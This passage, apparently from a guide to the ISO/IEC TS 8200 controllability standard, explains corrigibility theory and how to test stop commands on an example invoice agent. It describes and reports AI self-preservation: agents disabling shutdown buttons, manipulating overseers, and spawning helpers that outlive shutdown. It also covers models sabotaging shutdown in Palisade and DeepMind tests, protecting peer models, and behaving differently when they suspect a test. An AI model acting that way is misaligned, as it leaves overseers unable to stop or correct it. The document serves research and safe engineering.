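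If c, the reward for being shut down, is below 95, the agent does better by disabling the button. If c is above 100, it does better by getting the clerk to press the button, perhaps by making alarming mistakes on purpose. Only a value between 95 and 100 avoids both problems. If a new customer doubles the day's invoices, the safe range moves to 195–200, so no fixed reward works for long.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way around this. He imagined an AI system and a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the system if it misbehaves. A clever system would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues express this indifference with a correction term, f, that depends on the agent's first action, a:

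```
U = U_N            if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a)     if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]
```

U_N is the utility function for normal work, U_S is the one that rewards shutting down, and E is the expected value. The correction term f adds the utility the agent would have expected without the interruption and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Both cases then have the same expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability that someone presses the button. It still shuts down when someone presses it, because f is fixed by then and only U_S depends on what the agent does next.

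The method fails when the agent builds something. Suppose the invoice agent writes a helper program to send payments, and including a stop function takes one point of effort. Without the stop function, the helper would keep sending payments after a shutdown, an outcome that scores −1,000 under U_S.

| | With a stop function | Without a stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
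| Shutdown score, if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total, if somebody presses it | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because the correction term cancels the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how little the agent gains by leaving the function out or how large the penalty is. The agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to use resources to keep the button working.

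This behaviour also gives the agent, in effect, an incentive to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so that waiting is worth 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, and the correction term makes the whole plan worth 10.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expected values might fix the coin problem, but they find the helper problem harder. Armstrong's own version of the method avoids the helper problem but makes the agent act on false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. Soares and colleagues also point out that "shut down" is hard to define. An agent that controls machinery on a building site could endanger people by stopping everything at once, and might need hours or days to dismantle what it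 had started. Choosing a fallback state raises the same difficulty.

### The off-switch game

An agent could also have a positive reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human decides well, the robot can learn from being switched off that the action was bad.

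Suppose the invoice agent is evaluating an unusual payment. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the payment is worth +10 to the company and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a clerk who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

If a clerk reviews an automated system's payments and blocks all the bad ones and none of the good ones, the system does best by deferring to the clerk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it gains by deferring when it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad.

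If the clerk makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the payment is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p, which is better than paying at once only if p is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent gives the payment a probability g of being good, and g is at least one half, it should defer only if p is below 1 − g, its own estimated chance of being wrong if it pays at once. An agent that is 99% sure the payment is good will defer only to a clerk who errs less than once in a hundred decisions.

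Clerks rarely make both kinds of error equally often. If a clerk approves a share m of bad payments and rejects a share q of good ones, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − q) − 4m. If the clerk approves everything (m = 1, q = 0), deferring is worth 2, the same as paying at once. Careless approval alone therefore never gives the agent a reason to bypass the clerk, but wrong rejections can. If the clerk missed 61% of bad payments, the same share of silent defects that programmers missed in the earlier experiment, the agent would do better to bypass the clerk if the clerk also rejected more than about 26% of good payments.

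Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have an off switch. For example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer one to a toddler it is taking to preschool. They also show that an agent becomes less useful if it is too unsure of its goal. In their model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, find out more by itself and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the robot may hold and any pattern of human error, but the robot's incentive to leave the switch working still depends on those beliefs.

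#### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need a stop button most when something has gone wrong, and that what has gone wrong may be the very beliefs that make the agent defer. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign in the agent's goal, so that the agent values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty agent takes the risky action and disobeys the order to shut down, because whatever it learns from the human, it still values the risky action above the safe one.

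This disaster happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the human would be better off without the agent. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and press the button if the agent disobeys. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points on average.

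OpenAI researchers reported one such error in 2019. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model overnight, and the model learned to write the kind of text its human raters were told to rate lowest.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as few assumptions as possible, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. This is a good argument for the two-part design in TS 8200, which places the control system outside the AI model. But hard-coding also fails if the faulty agent can reach its goal by a route on which the button does not work, because the agent will take that route. The invoice agent's module, for example, protects the company only while every payment has to pass through it.

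### Agents that learn while people interrupt them

An agent that keeps learning while in use could learn to avoid the clerk who oversees it, even if nobody gave it a reason to resist at the start. Suppose it can send large payments through two channels. The clerk watches channel A, where each payment sent earns the agent 10 points. The clerk makes the agent hold half of these payments, and a held payment earns nothing. Nobody watches channel B, where each payment earns 8 points. Whether the agent moves to channel B depends on how it learns.

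Two common learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning, estimate the value of a step from what can happen next. SARSA uses the action that actually follows, including any the clerk forces on the agent. It values channel A at (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, so the agent learns to use channel B. Q-learning uses the best available next action, regardless of which action follows. It values channel A at 10, so the agent keeps using channel A, where the clerk can see it.

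Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called this second property safe interruptibility in 2016. An agent has it if interruptions do not change what the agent ends up learning to do. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, methods like Q-learning have this property as long as there are some limits on how often people interrupt. SARSA must be modified to learn from the action the agent would have chosen by itself. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) identifies the key idea as treating an interruption as a change inside the agent rather than something the environment does to it.

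Safe interruptibility matters for ISO/IEC TS 8200 because clause 7.2.2 sets separate requirements for continuous learning systems. If a system's training ends before its release, testers can check how it responds to a stop command and expect the same response later. But if it keeps learning, every use of the stop command can also become training data. For example, a company that retrains its invoice agent each month on the payments that went through would unintentionally reward whatever made clerks less likely to object.

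The property is narrower than corrigibility. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning agents act as if they will always behave optimally in future, and so disregard the possibility that someone will change them. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to prepare for them, so it might leave payments half finished at times when the clerk often steps in.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

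Thornley (2024) argues in *The shutdown problem* that these difficulties are general rather than flaws in particular designs, and proves three theorems about agents that meet a few seemingly harmless conditions.

Thornley's first theorem is about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Thornley assumes that the agent ranks its options consistently, thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of a better outcome, and cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. He proves that such an agent will try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers to keep running, and will try to cause them to press it if it prefers to stop. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

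According to the second theorem, useful agents will rarely lack a preference about when they stop. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Suppose the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values three facts in a short run and two in a long run equally, one more fact on either side breaks the tie. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference about when it stops in at least 30.

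The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. Thornley shows that the same agent would give up 50 facts now to avoid being shut down before the next step. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also sacrifice more to control the shutdown button.

Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate one of the first theorem's conditions. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent trained not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button or create a copy of itself without one. It might also tamper despite its dislike if an unusually large reward were available.

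### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops the assumption that preferences are complete. Thornley suggests training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation, from start to shutdown. A POST agent reliably chooses the better of two trajectories of the same length, but chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

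People have similar preferences, though the pattern may seem incoherent. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A common objection is that others can exploit such a person through a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

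Thornley proves that, when outcomes are uncertain, POST and some other conditions together imply a rule called Neutrality+. An ordinary agent weighs the value of each trajectory length by its probability, while an agent that follows Neutrality+ ignores those probabilities and, in effect, adds up the values. Suppose the invoice agent's work is worth 10 if it stops today and 100 if it runs all week, with equal chances. Blocking the pause button would lower either value by 1 but raise the chance of a full week to 90%. An ordinary agent would block the button because its expected value would rise from 55 to 90, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ would not, because its total would fall from 110 to 108.

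| | Leave the button alone | Block the button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 |
| Neutrality+ | 10 + 100 = 110 | 9 + 99 = 108 |

The ordinary agent blocks the shutdown button, while the neutral one leaves it alone because blocking it has only a downside. The rule does not require the agent to have good goals. Thornley argues that even an agent that cares only about making paperclips would not resist shutdown under the rule.

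The neutral agent would still delete the stop function if doing so freed some memory and so added a point in both cases, because its score would rise from 110 to 11 + 101 = 112. The agent won't sacrifice points either to avoid shutdown or to keep shutdown possible, so developers would still need to protect the stop function from damage the agent might do during ordinary work.

#### Results in 2026

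*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of training such agents. An agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. For example, after four long runs in a row, a fifth long run earns 0.81 times the normal reward and a short one earns 1.23 times. Because the agent cannot remember which lengths it has already chosen, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can in the time available.

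The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collected given how long it had chosen to run, and neutrality, which is 1 when an agent chooses each of two run lengths equally often. On grids they had not seen in training, the agents scored about 0.75 on both. An agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.75. The agents were 11% to 18% more useful than agents with ordinary training. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

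The training therefore carries over to new examples of the same task. But collecting coins on a grid of at most 25 squares is very different from running a company's payments, and Cullen and colleagues call their evidence early.

#### Thorstad's reply

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions both the theorems and the remedy. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop, but a request can change those preferences. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down also gives the agent evidence that continuing may do serious harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to disobeying them, so one of the theorem's conditions would not hold.

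Thorstad mainly disputes that these arguments support fears of an existential catastrophe. He thinks justifying those fears would require much stronger assumptions about agents' goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly criticises an older theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues on why agents tend to avoid shutdown. One of its objections is that results about most possible changes to an agent's goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave.

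These are fair objections to predictions of disaster, but a company worries about smaller harms, such as losing money when an invoice agent ignores a pause command during a fraud. The dog example also assumes that someone makes the request. If an agent hides a fault from the clerk's dashboard, the clerk doesn't know to make the request, and the agent never receives the warning that might have changed its behaviour. Carey's faulty agent shows that even when an agent takes a request as evidence, the request may not change its choice.

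Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. If pressing a button lengthens a run from two steps to five and brings a much larger coin within reach, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time. The loss can be as large as the difference between the coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning, but argue that an agent that always chose the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown. A company loses little by using a neutral agent to handle invoices, because it can decide how long the agent runs, but neutrality would suit a space probe poorly because the probe has to keep itself working for years.

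### How controllability and corrigibility differ

Controllability concerns what people can do to a system, while corrigibility concerns how the system responds when they try. The two differ on four points:

| | Controllability | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed goals | None; the system may be a simple program | The agent has a goal that being stopped could frustrate |
| Who may command | Any authorised person or other external agent | The agent's programmers |
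| Successor systems | The definition does not mention them | New systems must also accept correction |
| Manipulation of the controller | The definition does not mention it | The agent must not manipulate or deceive |

A system can be corrigible or controllable without being both. An agent that is willing to stop but has no working stop command is corrigible but not controllable. If a scheming agent must send every payment through a module it cannot alter, at least its payments are controllable, even though the agent is not corrigible.

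The difference in who may command an agent matters when one company builds it and another uses it. An agent that accepted correction only from its provider's programmers could ignore the clerk at the company using it. ISO/IEC's definition handles this better because it refers to authorisation, but the agent or its control module then needs a way to recognise who is authorised. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing agents, lets the agent check that a shutdown request is valid before it responds. Without this check, anyone who could e-mail the agent could stop the company's payments, but the agent could also use the check as an excuse to delay.

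Successor systems are already a practical problem, because a helper program the agent has started on another computer can keep running after the agent is told to stop. If engineers counted the helper as part of the system, the two conditions of controllability would apply to it too, provided that someone knew it existed. Corrigibility would require the agent not to create a helper that people cannot stop.

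The clearest gap in TS 8200's two conditions is that they don't rule out manipulation. Suppose the invoice agent displays its state accurately and obeys every command, but adds a false note to doubtful payments saying that the supplier will sue if the money is late. If clerks approve more payments because of the note, the agent undermines their control while meeting both conditions. Showing clerks the original invoice helps here too, as does limiting what the agent may write to them.

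An agent that is rewarded for being shut down might also manipulate people, for example by frightening them into stopping it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) still proposes giving agents the goal of being shut down, partly because an agent that escaped control would then switch itself off and not harm anyone. The paper argues that the manipulation problem, which Soares and colleagues had raised, is not so serious. It would be serious enough for the invoice agent, because deliberately making a few wrong payments would be an easy way to get the clerk's attention.

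### Systems with no stake in being stopped

From an engineer's point of view, most of this theory is irrelevant to most of the systems that TS 8200 covers. A program that scores credit applications has no plan that a shutdown could interrupt, and a fuel injection controller cannot persuade anyone to leave the engine running. Thornley makes the same point about MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. Soares and colleagues also write that it is easy to program simple agents to stop. The problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown button or manipulating the people who might press it.

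ISO/IEC therefore had good reason to define controllability without reference to a system's goals. Requiring every maker of credit software to prove that its product would not resist shutdown would raise costs without improving safety. Such systems are much more likely to fail because of broken connections, overloaded servers or badly placed buttons than because they resist shutdown.

The case is weaker for agents built on language models, which fall under the same definition. The invoice agent reads messages, plans several steps ahead and may be able to write and run programs. Whether it has a "stake" in anything is hard to establish, but a company can find out what the agent is able to do to its own controls:

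- Can it change or switch off the module that passes on the stop command?
- Can it start programs that keep running after it stops?
- Can it make payments by a route that avoids the module?
- Can it influence what the clerk sees or believes?

If the answer to all four questions is no, controllability is enough for practical purposes, and the agent's disposition hardly matters. If any answer is yes, the company can remove that ability or look for evidence that the agent will not misuse it. Removing it is usually better, because no theory described here guarantees a corrigible agent and an access restriction is easier to check than a disposition. The exception is the agent's ability to influence the clerk's view of the case, since an agent that could tell the clerk nothing would be of little use.

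### The danger of full obedience

The safety of an agent that accepts every instruction depends on who is instructing it. If a thief steals the clerk's password, a perfectly obedient invoice agent will empty the account when told to. Even a legitimate controller may be dishonest or mistaken, or may understand the situation as poorly as the toddler in the car. Thornley's papers on shutdown set this problem aside by assuming, for simplicity, that all humans want the same things.

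A system can accept a stop command without obeying every command. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, requires an agent to let people correct it, but the agent could still refuse to help with a fraud. Pausing the invoice agent by mistake delays some payments, while a mistaken order to pay may lose the money for good. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop the agent, but to require two people to approve a new supplier or a higher payment limit.

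Letting anyone stop a system works only where stopping is fairly harmless. An insulin pump that stopped at anyone's command could kill the patient. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because agents should not respond to shutdown requests in the same way everywhere. Designers could restrict the pump's stop command to the patient and medical staff, and have the pump fall back to a fixed safe dose.

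Correction also includes changing an agent's goals, and obedience can be more dangerous there than in shutdown. Someone who can retrain the invoice agent can teach it to approve a friend's invoices, and a fully corrigible agent would help them do it. The company therefore needs checks on the people who can change the agent, such as a second signature for every change and a log that the person making the change cannot edit.

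## Testing that control works

Anyone who changes the invoice agent can break its stop command without noticing. For example, an engineer who speeds up the payment queue may leave the stop command waiting behind the queued payments. The company can find such faults by testing the command before the agent goes live and again after each change.

### Verification and validation

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TS 8200 divides this testing into verification and validation. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use.

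Suppose the specification requires the agent to stop within three seconds of a pause command, and it stops in two. The command passes verification. But an agent that sends five payments a second sends ten more in those two seconds, worth about €14,000 at the earlier average. If the company needs the command to contain a fraud, it may fail validation because the three-second limit was too long.

Machine-learning engineers use the word "validation" differently. They compare candidate models on "validation data" before choosing one. The chosen model has done better than the others on that data, but it may still be unsuitable for a company's payments.

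Clause 9 has headings for functional and non-functional testing under verification. A functional test of the pause command checks that the agent ends up suspended. A non-functional test might measure how long the suspension takes to happen, or check whether the command still works when the queue is full.

Validation includes a heading for retrospective validation, which in drug manufacturing means judging a process already in use by its past records. A company that bought its invoice agent before writing a test plan could do the same with the agent's log. If the log recorded 46 pauses in two years, and the only two that took more than a minute both fell on the last day of a quarter, the company would have found a load problem without running a test.

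The two annexes of TS 8200 give optional (informative) examples of the resulting documents, one for verification and one for validation. A useful verification record for the invoice agent would include the versions of the model and the control module, the starting state, the command, the expected and actual results, and the time taken. The validation record would include the purpose, such as containing a fraud, the clerks who took part, and the losses that were still possible. Companies that follow TS 42119-2 must also meet the documentation requirements of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, a general standard for software tests.

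### Twenty cases for the invoice agent

The agent has five states and four control points, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 cases. This table gives the state in which the agent should end up after each command:

| Starting state | Pause | Reject a payment | Lower the payment limit | Revoke bank credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Suspended | Idle | Idle | Suspended |
| Preparing | Suspended | Preparing | Preparing | Suspended |
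| Awaiting approval | Suspended | Idle | Awaiting approval | Suspended |
| Paying | Suspended | Paying | Paying | Suspended |
| Suspended | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended |

The state changes in nine cases and stays the same in eleven. The eleven also need testing, because ISO/IEC define a transition as a change to another state "or to the same state", and some of the worst faults would show up in those cases. The next table works through seven of the twenty cases, using invented time limits.

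| Starting state and command | Expected result | Time limit | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing, pause | Suspended, with the draft saved | 2 s | The draft still reaches the clerk for approval |
| Awaiting approval, reject | Idle, with the payment dropped | 2 s | The same invoice returns as a new draft |
| Awaiting approval, lower the limit below the draft's amount | Awaiting approval, but approval no longer releases the payment | 5 s | The clerk approves and the bank receives the order |
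| Paying, pause | No new orders, then suspended once the bank has answered | 1 s for new orders, 30 s for the new state | A second order reaches the bank |
| Paying, reject | Paying, with a notice that the order has already gone | 2 s | The screen shows "rejected" |
| Paying, revoke credentials | Suspended, and the bank refuses later orders | 60 s | The bank accepts a test order |
| Suspended, pause | Suspended | 2 s | The agent starts again |

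The last row matters because a nervous clerk who presses the pause button twice will restart the agent if the button works as an on-off switch. In the fifth row, the bank still has the order, but a clerk who sees "rejected" will not try to recall the payment.

Pausing an agent during a payment needs two time limits because the transition has two parts, which ISO/IEC call launching and adaptation. During launching, the system carries out its internal operations, sometimes too quickly for anyone to record them. During adaptation, it adjusts to the reaction of its surroundings until it reaches the intended state. The agent can stop creating orders almost at once, but it then has to wait for the bank to respond to the order it has already sent.

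The tester should also keep watching the agent after it reports that it has stopped. ISO/IEC describe a state as stable if its parameters and observable characteristics stay the same, within a tolerance, for a specified period. An agent that shows "suspended" and sends a payment four minutes later has failed the test. The tester should look for that payment in a test bank account, because the agent's log may be wrong.

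Testing commands one at a time does not cover sequences. There are 5 × 4² = 80 ways to give two commands in a row and 320 ways to give three. Under the risk-based approach in TS 42119-2, testers rank possible failures by likelihood and severity and prioritize their tests accordingly. They would certainly test "pause" followed by "revoke credentials", since a clerk who suspects an intruder may use both. Rejecting two payments while the agent is idle would be a lower priority.

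#### Letting software check the combinations

A computer can go through far more cases than a human tester. The third part of the same series, which is still in development, covers mathematical and simulation methods that complement testing. The draft of ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025) went back to the committee in October 2025. A second version, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), entered the approval stage on 6 February 2026.

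One method in the 2025 draft is model checking. Engineers describe the system as states and transitions and write down a rule, such as "pause always leads to suspended". Software then explores the states that the description allows. If the rule fails, the software generally shows the engineers the path that led to the violation. An agent with ten payments in progress has the 1,001 arrangements counted earlier, or 4,004 cases when each is combined with four commands, which a computer can check easily but would be tedious to check by hand.

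ISO/IEC calls a checking method sound if every rule it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it reports every rule that holds. Soundness is more important for a stop command, because wrongly reporting that the command works leaves the fault in place, while a false alarm takes an engineer some time to investigate.

Model checking suits the control module much better than the language model because, as ISO/IEC point out, formally verifying deep neural networks is computationally hard even for basic properties. Model checking also verifies only the engineers' description of the module, so only a test of the module itself will reveal whether it differs from that description.

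### Load, lost contact and handovers

All 20 cases could pass when the system's workload is light and fail at the end of the month, when it is heavier. ISO/IEC list limited resources and lost communication among the causes of an out-of-control state, so the company should deliberately create both conditions in a copy of the system connected to a test account.

For the load test, the tester fills the queue with 10, then 100, then 500 invoices and gives the pause command 20 times at each level. The tester judges each level by its slowest result, not the average. If the agent always stops within a second at 100 invoices but once takes 40 seconds at 500, the pause command is waiting for something it should bypass.

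The test for lost contact checks the watchdog timer, which blocks payments after a minute without a signal from the clerk's console. The tester cuts the connection for 50 seconds, which should change nothing, and then for 70 seconds, which should stop all payments. When the connection returns, the agent should stay suspended until an authorised person restarts it.

Another useful test is to cut the connection in one direction only, so that the pause command reaches the agent but the confirmation does not come back. The clerk then cannot tell whether the agent has stopped and will probably press the button again, which is another reason to test pausing an agent that is already suspended.

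A transfer of control needs its own test because the commands may work before and after the handover but not during it. In the earlier example, the control module hands forty payments to the clerk. The tester crashes the software just after the clerk has confirmed and before the module has released its control points. After the restart, either the clerk or the module should hold the control points for all forty payments. If the clerk has 23 and the module has 17, the handover did not run as a single transaction. The tester should also press "pause" halfway through a handover, since a clerk who has just learned of a possible fraud may well do the same.

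### Why one pass proves less for a learned model

A conventional control module that has stopped the agent once will normally do so again under the same conditions, but a language model may not, because its output can vary even when the input stays the same. ISO/IEC also warn that slight changes in input can make an AI system's behaviour unstable. For example, a model that stops when a clerk writes "stop all payments" may carry on when the clerk writes "hold off on this supplier until I've called them".

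TS 42119-2 therefore adds two levels to the usual sequence of software tests. Engineers test the quality of the data and then the model after testing single units of code and before testing how the parts work together. For the invoice agent, a unit test might check the module's pause function, a model test would check how the language model responds to different requests to stop, and a system test would run the 20 cases.

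Model tests need many trials. By the same calculation as for the planted errors, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after a hundred trials without a failure, and about 0.3% after a thousand. These limits apply only to the mix of requests and situations that the testers tried, so a thousand trials with one wording provide little evidence about how the model will respond to another.

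The company can avoid much of this work by sending the stop command to the control module instead of the model. It would still have to test the model on tasks the module cannot do, such as telling the clerk accurately which payments were unfinished.

ISO/IEC call it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once a system is in use. A calendar alone is not enough, though. For the invoice agent, these events should also trigger a repeat:

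- The provider installs a new version of the model, even if it describes the update as minor.
- Someone changes the agent's instructions, tools or permissions.
- Engineers change the control module or the connection to the bank.
- The incoming invoices change, for example because the company starts buying from another country.
- A real stop fails or takes longer than its limit.

Which tests the company should repeat depends on the event. A new connection to the bank mainly affects the ten cases that involve pausing the agent or revoking its credentials, plus the tests for load and lost contact. After a new model version, the company should repeat the model tests and all 20 cases, because the new version may prepare payments faster or use its tools differently.

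### Whether language models let people shut them down

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models accept a shutdown that interrupts their work. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so less often.

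Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with changed instructions and described the results in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They ran 1,000 trials of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Trials in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
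| The instructions state that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, including harmless attempts to hand in answers early, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The first figure therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials. The rise from 84% to 100% came partly from the clearer instructions also explaining how to comply. In some earlier failures, the model had done nothing, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown.

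#### Two readings of the same behaviour

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to complete the task and did not know which instruction took priority. If a drive to survive had caused the resistance, the threat of replacement should have made the models resist again. They do not rule out a weak preference for survival, but think this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

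Palisade then ran a second study with o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, using its own stricter instructions. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that these reduced resistance but often did not end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's new instructions in their own environment and also found them less effective than their own instructions. According to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, Palisade considers it a problem that nobody can robustly explain why models sometimes resist.

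Palisade also attributes much of the resistance to a drive to finish the task, so the two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest. The harder dispute is over how reassuring that explanation is. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one reader objected that an agent which resists shutdown to finish its work is doing what theorists had predicted, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every such behaviour. A co-author replied that the risk is much easier to manage if a plain instruction can override the behaviour than if the model has a lasting goal of its own.

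The DeepMind results are good evidence that wording had a large effect in this environment, but weaker evidence that a company can rely on wording, because Palisade's instructions were also strict and some models still resisted. Even a score of 100% over a thousand trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean up to 75 failures a year for a provider whose customers pause their agents 25,000 times a year. The company should instruct its invoice agent that a stop command overrides unfinished payments, since that sentence is easy to add. It should then test the agent with and without the sentence to see how much the agent's compliance depends on it.

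#### Newer models

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a finding by a Google DeepMind team that fits the earlier explanation. When the researchers removed language stressing the importance of the goal from their prompts, the risk of a model scheming or sabotaging something to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. They added that companies hardly ever use such language. All the models in the experiment date from 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

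Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes protected a model with which it had a history of positive interactions. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task, which makes the behavior harder to attribute to such instructions.

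AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a similar study from Stuttgart and Oxford. Researchers told AI agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary, and in 38.3% of cases the agents tried to prevent the shutdown. This figure deserves some caution because the report is based on an article in another news outlet, the German newspaper Bild.

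These studies concern the controller more than the system it controls. ISO/IEC allow one learned system to control another, and a company might well use a language model to watch its invoice agent at night. The company would then have to test both whether the watching model gives the stop command when it should and whether the agent obeys. A fixed rule, such as a daily limit at the bank, does not rely on a model to decide when to stop the agent.

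OpenAI disclosed one case from real use, according to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report. An internal model working as a research assistant had learned from a chat that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead it saved notes for a handover, alerted the researcher and, after receiving a missing access key, completed the move to the new environment itself. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misaligned behaviour, but said that models which prepare for shutdown could make other incidents worse. A test that recorded only whether the model stopped would have missed these preparations.

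### When the model suspects a test

A test predicts what a model will do in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. That is hard to check if the model identifies nearly every trial as a possible test.

In a hypothetical test, a model mentions such a suspicion in 480 of 500 trials. This does not show that the suspicion changed its behavior, but it leaves only 20 trials for comparison. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 20, its failure rate when it suspects nothing could be as high as 14%, regardless of how well it behaved in the other 480.

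Anthropic has audited its models with tools that read their internal activity, looking for signs that suspicion of a test affects what they do. cheema (2026) discusses these audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reveals little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

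It is hard to predict whether a model that suspects a safety test will behave better or worse than it would in real use. It may behave better, which makes the test result too favourable, but it may also resist shutdown because it treats the shutdown as part of a puzzle. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. The share was 89% among failures that occurred despite an instruction to allow shutdown. Some of that resistance might disappear in real use.

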